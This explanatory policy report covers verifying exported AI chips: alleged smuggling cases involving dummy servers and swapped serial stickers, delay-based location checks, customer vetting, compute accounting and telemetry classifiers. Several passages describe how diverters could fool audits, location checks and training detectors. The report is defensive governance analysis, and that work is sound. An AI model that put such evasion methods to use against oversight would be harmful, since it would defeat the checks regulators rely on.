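Prosecutors in New York allege that smugglers tried to get past inspections by putting serial-number stickers on fake servers and by influencing the auditors. In March 2026 they charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia chips: Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, who ran its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their end user. The defendants and the buyer allegedly had many of the servers repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China, including at least $510 million worth within a few weeks in spring 2025.

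The manufacturer's compliance team became suspicious, held up shipments and began audits, according to NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The indictment alleges that Chang and the buyer's executives then controlled the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and produced false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough data-centre space. The compliance team counted 2,107 servers at an audit in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). That many B300s would draw about 31 megawatts, so an auditor would naturally ask where the buyer could house them.

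Prosecutors say that the machines at that audit were non-working replicas and that the real ones had already gone to China. KEYT reported that one auditor was allegedly away, being entertained at the buyer's expense, while Sun supplied photographs and videos of the staged servers. In December 2025, the day before a Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto dummies. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered the inspector's questions.

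Sun pleaded guilty on 12 November to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large. The charges against Liaw and Chang are unproven. Super Micro is not a defendant. It says the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it has a "robust compliance program" (Tom's Hardware, *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware*, 2026).

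If the allegations are true, the August auditors needed a better test of each machine rather than a larger sample, because they counted thousands of servers and every one may have been fake. Equipment boxed in a warehouse is hard to test because it isn't running and the building may lack the power to start it. An inspector could pick a few boxes at random, take them under escort to a working data centre and switch them on there.

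### Megaspeed and the unopened boxes

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that develops AI data centres in Southeast Asia, also involves boxed servers. Its Malaysian sister company bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment containing Nvidia technology between June 2024 and February 2026, according to trade records cited in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China*. US officials suspect that some of the chips may have gone to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and in June 2025 BIS agents and Singaporean police checked Megaspeed in person, according to the U.S. Departments of Commerce and Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

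Nvidia carried out checks of its own. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months after delivery, and that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's efforts to inspect them. Nvidia got the impression that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then stopped sales, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*.

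The date of the stop is in dispute. Nvidia and the two departments give June 2025, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026) reports that Teter told a House committee he ordered it in October. Teter also indicated that Nvidia may not have told the server makers that sell its products in the region, which would have limited the ban's effect. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), drawing on Bloomberg's investigation, reports that Malaysian records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, after either date.

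Bloomberg also found that the count Nvidia gave US officials of chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners was 50,000 too low. An inspector relying on that count could have found every chip it included and still missed 50,000. In mid-November 2025 Nvidia said its checks had found everything where it should be. In December it said it had visited further warehouses holding the missing hardware, but it did not say how many chips were there. Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed equipment.

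The House committee also reported that Teter said that in 2025 he might not have seen a failure to locate up to 50 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. Whether that was reasonable depends on how many chips Nvidia looked for. Fifty missing from a random sample of 1,000 would suggest that about 5% of the whole stock was missing, while 50 missing from a full count of 100,000 could be a paperwork error.

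Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and is still investigating. Huang conceded that smugglers have taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but said the problem arises several sales down the line from Nvidia. Nvidia has also said that the claims about Megaspeed were "thoroughly investigated and debunked" last year, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with its statement that it is still investigating.

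Megaspeed denies any illegal transfer. In December 2025 it said that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had confirmed there was no evidence of violations, according to NDTV Profit's *Megaspeed Responds As Illegal Operations Allegations Surface Over Ex-Executive's Nvidia Ties*. But inspections can rule out violations only for the hardware that inspectors examined. Megaspeed has since hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census will be most useful if the firm starts from the sellers' serial numbers rather than Megaspeed's inventory, and switches on the machines it counts.

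### Who should do the checking

Both cases involved government inspectors and the seller's staff. Avellar and Grunewald propose adding independent auditors accredited by BIS, though no accreditation system exists yet.

| | Independence | Capacity | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government inspectors | No stake in the sale, but subject to their government's foreign policy | Small | Strong legal powers at home; abroad, usually need the host country's help |
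| Provider's own staff | Weak if the provider wants the next order, better if it still owns the machines | Large, with technical knowledge and sales records | By contract, and easily lost after a resale |
| Accredited auditors | Depends on who chooses and pays them | None yet; could grow with fees | By contract or licence condition |

BIS has little money for the work. Congress raised its budget by 23% for the 2026 fiscal year, reserving some of the money for policing chip exports, according to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*. The administration has asked for $450 million for 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would be enough. Abroad, inspectors also depend on others' cooperation, which is why BIS went to Megaspeed with Singaporean police. Singapore's home affairs ministry, in turn, complained in November that Super Micro, an American company, had cooperated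 only to a limited extent with Singapore's own investigation, which Super Micro disputes, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*.

The provider's staff know the equipment best and can visit far more sites, but the provider loses a customer if they find a diversion. Individual employees may also be compromised. In August 2026 Taiwan indicted nine people, reportedly including a senior Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees, over forged documents that allegedly covered up illegal exports, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). Huang told senators that he had not reported his relationship with a Megaspeed executive to Nvidia's board or to the government. Even if none of this affected any inspections, it gives outsiders a reason to want an independent check.

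Accreditation alone would not make an auditor independent. An auditor chosen and paid by the host has much the same incentive as a seller, and the "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro indictment shows how a host might use such an auditor. BIS could assign the auditors itself, change them from year to year and pay them from a fee on exporters. Auditors would also need the right to bring their own testing equipment, because accreditation would not help them tell a working server from an empty case.

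At the hypothetical site, the provider still owns the machines, so its staff can be trusted with more of the routine work than a seller's could. They could ask for checks on five chips a month and compare the results with the repair log. Once a year, an auditor chosen by neither the provider nor the host could pick 61 servers at random from the shipping records and test one accelerator in each. If the host had sent 60 servers across the border, the auditor would have a 95% chance of noticing. Officials from countries A and B would inspect the site together if the host refused to open a rack or could not account for a missing server within a few days.

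## Checking location over the network

Servers could be moved out of a building unnoticed between yearly inspections, and monthly return requests cover only a handful of chips. To fill these gaps, a verifier can send each accelerator a message over the network and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. This method, delay-based location verification, could check all 10,000 accelerators at the invented site every night without anyone entering the hall. Of the six location checks that Avellar and Grunewald compare, it is the only one they rate as both highly effective and non-invasive.

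### One timed exchange

A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, does the timing.

1. The landmark generates a random number, sends it to the server that holds the chip and starts its clock.
2. The server's ordinary processor passes the number to the accelerator, which signs it with a secret key, as it does in attestation.
3. The processor sends the signed reply back, and the landmark stops its clock.
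4. The landmark checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. It then repeats the exchange, perhaps twenty times, and keeps the fastest result.

Without the signature, any computer near the landmark could answer for the chip. Scott Best of the chip-technology company Rambus told Semiconductor Engineering that authenticated connections solve this problem (*Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*). The landmark uses only its own clock, so resetting the clock on the chip's server would not change the measurement. The landmark keeps the fastest result because congestion and detours can only slow a message down.

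### From milliseconds to kilometres

During the exchange, the signal covers the distance between landmark and chip twice. If *d* is that distance, *T* the round-trip time and *v* the fastest possible speed of the signal, then 2*d* cannot exceed *v* × *T*. Therefore:

*d* ≤ *v* × *T* / 2

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms), so a round trip of 10 ms puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server that timed it. A radio or laser link can be faster, because light covers about 300 km per ms in a vacuum. At that speed the limit is 1,500 km, which is safer because no signal can travel faster.

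Suppose the site and the landmark are both in Singapore.

| Fastest round trip | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at vacuum speed | Cities the vacuum limit cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km | Johor Bahru |
| 3 ms | 300 km | 450 km | Also Kuala Lumpur |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | Also Jakarta, Ho Chi Minh City and Bangkok |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Also Hong Kong and Guangzhou |
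| 40 ms | 4,000 km | 6,000 km | Also Shanghai, Beijing and Tokyo |

Apart from small islands that China occupies in the South China Sea, the Chinese territory nearest to Singapore is Hainan, almost 2,000 km away. A reply within 13 ms therefore rules out Hainan and the mainland, even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. That would be enough for an official who only wanted to know whether the chip was in China.

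The same reply would not show that the chip was still in Singapore. Only a reply within 2 ms would rule out Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. No realistic timing would distinguish a warehouse in Johor Bahru, just across the strait, from one in Singapore. A host could therefore move servers to Malaysia, a move that might need a US licence, and still pass the check.

The time the chip spends signing also increases the distance limits. If signing takes 5 ms, it adds 500 km to the fibre limit and 750 km to the vacuum limit. The verifier can subtract at most the shortest time in which that model of chip could sign.

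Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must be inside every landmark's circle. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining distances from landmarks to estimate where a chip is. Such estimates usually assume typical internet speeds, which makes them more precise but less certain than limits based on the speed of light. The best published algorithms have a median error below 10 km where landmarks are plentiful, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

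### Why a slow reply proves little

If the chip in Singapore took 40 ms to answer, it could be in Shanghai, or it could be in its usual rack, behind a busy router or on an indirect network route. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that went through Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km instead of the direct 7,500 km. It also found that the average round trip from Seoul to Shanghai took about as long as the one from Seoul to Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away.

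IAPS used real network measurements to illustrate how a regulator might interpret the results. In its example, a Japanese company buys a chip for a data centre in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The measured delay of 4.665 ms puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka, so it cannot be in China. If the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the delay rises to 24.24 ms and the limit to 4,848 km. Both Tokyo and Shanghai are within that distance of Osaka, so the regulator would have to investigate.

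IAPS treats these delays as one-way times, although published ping times normally cover the round trip. If these delays are round-trip times, both distances should be halved, to about 467 km and 2,424 km, but the conclusions would be the same.

A host can deliberately slow a chip's replies, but this only makes the chip's location less certain. AI Frontiers notes that the area where the chip could be might then cover the whole globe, which would itself look suspicious. IAPS suggests that the verifier treat the location as unconfirmed if a reply exceeds a fixed time limit.

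The drawback is that chips in their declared location will sometimes respond too slowly to meet the time limit. After some experiments with real ping times, IAPS thought this could happen in more than half of cases if the verifier based the limit on the speed of light in a vacuum. Landmarks closer to the chips would reduce the problem.

A verifier can also compare a chip with its neighbours. Suppose an inspector at the hypothetical site counts the servers on installation day, and every accelerator responds to a landmark in the same city within 0.8 ms. If 1,000 of them later take 6 ms while the rest still take 0.8 ms, an inspector should check whether the 125 servers that hold them are still there, because a change in the network's route would more likely slow the whole hall.

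### Satellite positions and internet addresses

GPS is an alternative to network checks and can be accurate to about 3 metres, but an attacker can imitate the satellite signals that a receiver uses to work out its position. IAPS cites a demonstration that cost about $200, and another in which University of Texas researchers steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting it. Satellite signals also often do not reach inside data centres. Receivers that resist false signals usually need extra hardware, such as more antennas, and encrypted GPS is reserved for military use.

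An internet address is easier to collect but just as easy to disguise. Krishnan, Smith and colleagues (2026) warn in *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads*, a draft technical standard, that a virtual private network or proxy can make a machine seem to be somewhere else. Positioning by mobile-phone masts or wifi would typically require an antenna on the chip.

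These methods are still useful for checking a company that has little to gain from cheating and much to lose if caught. For example, if a site's internet address suddenly moved to another country, a verifier would have good reason to ask why.

### Trials on real chips

Engineers have demonstrated the timed exchange on Nvidia's H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the demonstration used the H100's ability to prove its identity, and that its landmarks were servers rented through Google Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs in Google's data centres. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary". It is evidence that the exchange can work on an H100, but neither account gives a measured accuracy. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, puts the method's accuracy at about 50 miles (80 km) in *The Chip Security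 Act*, without citing a measurement.

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) rented other Nvidia GPUs as ordinary customers and checked whether they were where the provider said. One machine, supposedly in Sofia, timed its own connections to 30 distant reference points. The tightest limit from these timings placed it within 3,168 km of one of them, and the test could not rule out Reykjavik.

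They then reversed the direction and used RIPE Atlas, a public network of measurement devices, to time connections to the rented machines. For a server with a B200 chip, 169 devices responded. One reported a physically impossible time, probably because its registered location was wrong. The other 168 placed the server within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. For an older V100, the result was 270 km, which also ruled out all 11. The difference depended on how close the nearest device was. Its response time showed that the server was at most 79 km away from it for the B200 and 298 km for the V100.

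The 44 km figure may overstate the method's precision, because the devices timed the server's network connection and not a signed reply from the GPU. Alpay and Alpay identified the GPU separately, from tiny differences in how quickly its parts reach memory. This pattern barely changed during six hours of heavy use, but it ties the GPU to the timed connection less securely than a signed reply would. Waiting for a signature would probably make the check less precise.

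### What a landmark network would cost

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. According to Transformer, the second figure assumes 100 to 500 new servers a year at about $25,000 each. The 2024 IAPS study gave a lower estimate of less than $1 million for the whole scheme for several years, with at most several dozen landmarks, each costing up to $3,000 to set up and $6,500 a year to run.

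The estimates differ because they assume different numbers of landmarks and different prices. A verifier who only wants to rule out China and Russia needs a few landmarks in each of the Americas, Africa, Australia and western Europe, and more in the parts of Asia and eastern Europe closer to those two countries. Telling neighbouring cities apart would take many more. Either way, the servers are cheap compared with the chips. The highest estimate for a year of landmarks is 2.4% of the roughly $530 million that 10,000 GB200s would cost, and the network would serve every other site too.

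Neither estimate covers investigating the chips that fail. If 5% of the accelerators at the hypothetical site missed the time limit one night, the verifier would have 500 to investigate. Repeating the test over several days would clear many of them, but any site visits would need inspectors, and BIS already has too few.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has built an optional tool that uses the same principle, estimating a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to a December 2025 Reuters story carried by The Standard. An Nvidia official compared its accuracy to that of other internet-based services, and Reuters' sources said it could indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia presented it mainly as a way for customers to monitor their own GPUs, using an open-source program that they install themselves.

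Nvidia released the service, called Fleet Intelligence, in May 2026. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) says it is free for owners of data-centre GPUs from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and the later Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. However, Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence* says that attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. An H100's owner can therefore send Nvidia monitoring data, but the service does not verify cryptographically that the data came from that chip.

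According to Nvidia, the agent reports not only location but also how busy each GPU is, its memory use, the state of its connections, its hardware errors, and whether drivers and firmware match across the fleet. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*, citing The Register, adds power use, temperature and network delay. It says the hardware's certificate signs the data before they go to Nvidia's verification servers. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software cannot switch a GPU off or change how it works.

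#### Which customers must use it

Jacobs doubted that an optional tool would do much against smuggling, because a smuggler can decline to install it. Nvidia has since made the tool compulsory for some customers. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, a Tom's Hardware article drawing on a Bloomberg report, says that cloud companies in Southeast Asia must enrol before they can become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, which gives them preferred access to chips.

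On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. A neocloud is a company that specialises in renting out AI computing. The requirement does not apply to the neocloud Lambda, because it is American. The announcement also does not cover foreign banks or laboratories that buy accelerators for their own work, so the tool apparently remains optional for them.

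The requirement is Nvidia's own policy, not a law. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what the penalties are. Nvidia's obvious penalty is to stop selling to the customer, which would work best on a neocloud that wants more chips.

Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is ten times the number at the invented site but fewer than the 150,000 accelerators AWS and HUMAIN have discussed for a single facility.

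#### Who sees the data

Reports disagree about Nvidia's access to the location data. TechRadar says the tool will let Nvidia verify hardware identities and locations during BIS inspections. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* says the data go to a cloud service run by Nvidia. It adds that customers use the data to prove compliance, and that Nvidia does not use an automatic feed to search for smugglers on its own. Tom's Hardware likewise says Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer.

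These accounts are compatible if Nvidia stores the data but the customer decides when to share it. A smuggler could then withhold the evidence until an inspection. BIS would learn more if export licences required Nvidia to promptly report any GPU that stopped responding or changed country.

The tool's country-level accuracy is too coarse to confirm that chips are still in the data centre named on the export licence, although CafeF suggests that inspectors could use it for this. An inspector would need either landmarks close to the site or a visit. Nvidia has also promised physical checks after delivery.

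### Chips that cannot answer

A chip can reply only once it is installed, switched on and connected, so Avellar and Grunewald warn that the method cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage. This is a serious gap because smugglers typically divert chips in transit, according to Transformer. Servers that stay in their boxes after delivery, like some of Megaspeed's, cannot reply either.

A deadline would help. For example, BIS could require every exported accelerator to respond to a landmark server within 60 days of delivery, and send an inspector to look for any that didn't. A buyer could still claim that construction delays had prevented installation, but it would have to show the inspector the uninstalled accelerators.

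Chips at air-gapped sites can't respond to a landmark outside the building. An inspector could install a sealed landmark inside, but would then need to check that nobody had moved it with the servers. Such sites would have to use the Chip Security Act's other options, which are inspections and company statements. Even at a connected site, the host may have to open its firewall before a landmark can reach the chips.

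The result also depends on each chip's key staying secret. If someone extracted the key from an accelerator in China, a computer in Singapore could sign on its behalf and pass every timing test. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that the key is very small and difficult to remove. Extracting it would take highly specialised tools, and a smuggler with 1,000 diverted accelerators would have to extract 1,000 separate keys.

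A well-funded government might still think that worthwhile. Researchers have therefore looked for features that are harder to copy than a stored number, such as the memory timings that Alpay and Alpay measured. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) pursues the same idea. But Alpay and Alpay compared GPUs of different models, so their results do not show that memory timings could tell one B200 from another.

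The landmarks need protection too, because an attacker who controlled one could report false times. IAPS warns against placing landmarks where a hostile government could reach them, although keeping them out of reach makes measurements near that country's borders less precise. A verifier should use several landmarks, run by different companies where possible, so that a false result from one stands out.

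### Backdoors, privacy and lost sales

Some customers fear that a chip that reports its location might also obey hidden commands. In 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether its H20 chips had backdoors, or secret means of access. Nvidia said they did not, and its security chief, David Reber, wrote that there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'*.

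Critics also compare location checks to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that would have let US law enforcement read private messages. The CAIS Action Fund replies that a timed exchange needs no new hardware and gives no access to the chip's data. This answers the comparison well, but the group goes too far when it says that the Chip Security Act forbids kill switches. The act does not require them, but it does not ban them either.

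Customers' remaining worry is that Nvidia could later change the software. They can read the open-source agent's code and refuse a new version. They can't inspect the chip's firmware in the same way, but they already had to trust Nvidia's firmware before location checks existed.

The privacy objection is stronger against Fleet Intelligence than against a simple landmark test. Advocates point out that the landmark test reveals only a chip's rough location. The CAIS Action Fund adds that Nvidia's customers already share more revealing data, including power readings that could show when a company is training a model. Customers could refuse to share those readings while the service was voluntary, but neoclouds outside the United States are losing that choice. Nvidia could answer much of the objection by offering a version that sends only a signed reply to the landmark.

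Industry groups, including the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, argued in July 2025 that the technology needed a full feasibility review before Congress required it. Some critics said that major changes to chip designs take two to three years. Petrie replied that the necessary key is already in Nvidia's chips, and IAPS thought a working system might take as little as six months. Nvidia's rollout has since weakened the claim that the idea is infeasible, but it does not show how often chips that are where their owners say they are would fail the test. This matters a great deal to companies that could lose their supply over a false alarm.

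Companies also worry that foreign buyers will choose suppliers that do not track their chips, such as China's Huawei. Advocates of tracking expect the opposite, because a government that can check where chips are may allow more exports to countries with a high risk of smuggling. For now, neoclouds outside the United States are being asked to accept tracking without that benefit. For example, the November rule's licence requirement still applies to a data centre in Malaysia that proves every night that its chips are there.

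## Checking users and use from the operator's records

A data centre in Malaysia could pass its location check every night while engineers at a restricted company in another country used its chips. An acceptable user can also do forbidden work. Avellar and Grunewald note that, even before the November rule, BIS had warned Americans that they may need a licence to help train an AI model if they know it will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for an organisation based in a country under a US arms embargo.

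An inspector looking at the racks would find nothing wrong in either case. The evidence is in the records the operator keeps to run the site and bill for it. These records are most useful when the operator and the tenant are different companies, because a tenant that runs its own machines also keeps its own records.

### What an operator already knows

*Governing Through the Cloud* points out that cloud companies already collect detailed records to bill customers, allocate machines and show that they delivered the service they promised. An operator can therefore learn a good deal without reading a tenant's data.

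| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and payments | The customer's legal name, address and bank | Who owns the customer, and whom it works for |
| Account list and login history | Which accounts may use the machines, and when they do | Who is at the keyboard |
| Allocation log | Which chips each account had, and for how long | Whether the chips were busy |
| Usage and power readings | How hard the chips worked | What they computed |
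| Network volume | How much data entered and left | What the data contained |

The 2024 paper judged it highly feasible for cloud companies to keep such records, and feasible for them to estimate how much computing a large job uses. It also concluded that they could probably verify large customers' identities and recognise large training jobs, but could not check the particular code or data in a job without looking at them. Servers that hide a tenant's memory from the operator make checking code or data harder, but the operator still has the allocation log because it has to allocate the chips.

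### Checking who the customer is

Banks must establish who their clients are before handling their money, a practice called "know your customer" (KYC). Avellar and Grunewald propose a more thorough version for high-risk chip sales, such as orders that don't fit the buyer's needs.

1. The exporter or an accredited auditor collects the customer's registration number, address, ownership structure, directors and main shareholders. It also asks what the customer will use the chips for and where.
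2. It searches for these names on US government lists, including the Entity List and the lists of sanctioned parties and military end users. Because tracing owners by hand is slow, it can use a commercial service that searches company filings automatically.
3. It signs a form confirming that it ran the searches, verified the owners and resolved any warning signs, and sends the form to BIS.

The ownership search is the most important part. Suppose the tenant at the invented site is a company in country C that belongs to a holding company in country D, which belongs to a group in Shanghai. A search for the tenant's name might find nothing, but tracing its owners would show that it needs a licence to use more than a small part of the site. A commercial service can miss the link if its data are old or country D does not publish shareholders.

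A customer check also covers only the customer's situation on the day it is done. Avellar and Grunewald rate such checks as moderately effective, and consider them a screen before export rather than a way to monitor users afterwards. An operator that rents out chips for five years has to repeat the check.

Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's guide to the November rule, recommends that data centres' contracts forbid customers from reselling access to restricted companies and let the data centre audit, suspend and terminate accounts. The firm also advises lenders to check export compliance before financing a data centre. Such checks would help with the vehicles that own leased chips, which might otherwise monitor only whether the rent is paid.

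Someone also has to review the sellers' checks, since a seller that wants the order has a reason not to look too hard. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, sellers would upload a report on each large customer to a BIS website. The website would compare the reports with export licences and shipping records, and flag any large customer that had not been reported. BIS staff would then review the high-risk cases. An exporter that never reported a customer could still escape notice if the sale did not appear in BIS's own records, for example because a foreign reseller handled it.

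### Comparing the declared use with the business

A customer can give its true identity and still misstate its plans. Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking each large customer to declare its line of business, the work it intends to run and where it will run it. An auditor with local knowledge would then compare the declaration with company registers, annual reports and financial statements. The auditor would ask, for instance, why a small biology laboratory is renting thousands of accelerators.

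They rate this check's effectiveness as low, because a determined customer could set up or buy a company whose business would justify heavy computing. The check is also meant only for customers above a certain size, and some of the most worrying work, such as designing a biological weapon, may not need much computing. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these cases but burden many more innocent customers.

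Company records can confirm what a business does, but not what its chips are doing. For example, a retailer's accounts would support its claim to BIS's exemption for recommender systems, but the retailer could still train a text generator on the same machines. Katten adds that the rule's introduction seems to contradict the exemption, because it states that operators serving such systems need a licence after 90 days. An operator should therefore ask BIS before relying on the exemption.

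### Counting the computing

Avellar and Grunewald rate audits of the capacity that each customer receives as moderately effective, one level above the comparison with company records. The operator collects its allocation logs and bills, and calculates each customer's total number of operations:

operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

Utilisation is a chip's average speed as a fraction of its peak speed. The operator adds up each customer's jobs, checks the sum against the hours it billed, and reports the totals to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year.

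Suppose that each of the invented site's 10,000 accelerators has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, about that of an H100 working with the 16-bit numbers common in training. If utilisation averages 40%, the total for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, is:

10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 10,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A tenant that spent the whole month training one model would therefore slightly exceed that threshold.

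Suppose 500 of the chips, in about 63 servers, are missing from the log, perhaps because the operator listed them as under repair while the tenant kept using them.

| Version of the account | Operations in 30 days |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 chips, 40% utilisation | 10.4 × 10^24 |
| 500 chips left out, 40% utilisation | 9.8 × 10^24 |
| All 10,000 chips, 30% utilisation | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| All 10,000 chips, 50% utilisation | 13.0 × 10^24 |

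Leaving out 5% of the chips moves the reported total from just above the EU limit to just below it. The effect is small in this example, because the incomplete log would show the tenant crossing the limit only a day and a half later if training continued. But at 40% utilisation, the 500 missing chips alone would perform 10^25 operations in about 19 months without appearing in any report.

An error in utilisation can matter more than the 500 missing chips, because a change of ten percentage points alters the monthly total by five times as much. Avellar and Grunewald would let operators who cannot measure utilisation assume a standard figure or infer it from power use. Such an estimate is good enough for a customer far below a limit, but an operator should measure utilisation for a customer near the limit.

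Comparing the log with the chips in the building is better than comparing customers' jobs with billed hours, which would not reveal the 500 chips if the operator never billed for them. Over 30 days, the site has 10,000 chips × 720 hours = 7.2 million chip-hours, and the log should list each one under a customer, maintenance or idle time. If the nightly attestation check counts 10,000 chips running and the log lists 9,500, the operator has to explain the other 500.

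*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) turns this comparison into a test for large hidden training runs. The data centre's operator tries to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. For example, if auditors at the invented site can confirm how 6 million of the month's chip-hours were used, the other 1.2 million could supply about 1.7 × 10^24 operations, a sixth of the EU limit. A hidden run using those hours could not pass the limit in one month, but it could in six if the same gap recurred, so auditors should carry unexplained hours forward from one report to the next.

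#### Capacity and customers split between accounts

The AI Act counts operations performed, whereas the November rule limits the combined speed of the chips a customer can access to 12 million TPP. The operator therefore needs to record both the total operations for the period and the largest number of chips each customer had at once. Katten recommends tracking this capacity by customer group across linked sites. If three subsidiaries of one Chinese company each rented 300 H100s, each would be under the limit of about 750 chips, but the group would exceed it with 900.

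A customer can also divide its work between operators. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) compares this with "structuring" in banking, in which criminals split a large payment into several that are too small to report. It proposes that cloud companies share information to recognise when one buyer is behind several accounts. Avellar and Grunewald propose a similar system, modelled on how banks share signs of fraud. Until such a system exists, a government could compare the operators' reports itself, provided every operator identifies the customer's ultimate owner in the same way.

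### Telling training from other work

The tenant that used 1.04 × 10^25 operations in a month might have trained one large model, trained twenty small ones or answered questions for millions of people. Only the first is likely to exceed the EU's limit. An operator can look for physical differences between training and inference to tell them apart without reading the tenant's data.

When a model answers a question, data pass through it once for each piece of text it produces. In training, the chips also work backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust its weights, which takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass. Large training jobs also keep their chips busy at the same time. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites measurements in cloud data centres in which training peaked at about 97% of the available power and inference at about 79%.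 At the invented site, where the servers can draw 18 megawatts, those peaks would be roughly 17.5 and 14.2 megawatts. But a popular chatbot on a busy day might draw as much power as a small training job, so power use alone is weak evidence of training.

#### Nine readings from each chip

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) combines several measurements. Nvidia's GPUs continuously report nine basic figures, including power draw, temperature, memory use and the volume of data passing between the GPU and the rest of the server. Reading them once a second does not noticeably slow the work. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as cryptocurrency mining and video processing.

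They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to recognise AI training from 30 seconds of readings. It was right 98.2% of the time. It also worked on a GPU model it had not seen, as long as it had been trained on the other eight.

The classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of the recordings that did not involve training. If all 10,000 accelerators at the hypothetical site were running a chatbot and the same rate applied, it would flag about 300 of them at any moment. One flagged chip would therefore be weak evidence of training, but an operator could reasonably ask questions if thousands stayed flagged for hours.

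The researchers also tried to disguise training so that the classifier would miss it. They slowed the chips, reduced memory use, copied the rhythm of cryptocurrency mining and mixed training with large amounts of inference. Over five rounds they made 20 families of disguise and retrained the classifier on each round's attempts. They also tested it on unfamiliar disguises by leaving one family at a time out of the retraining. On average it still recognised 92.2% of the omitted family as training.

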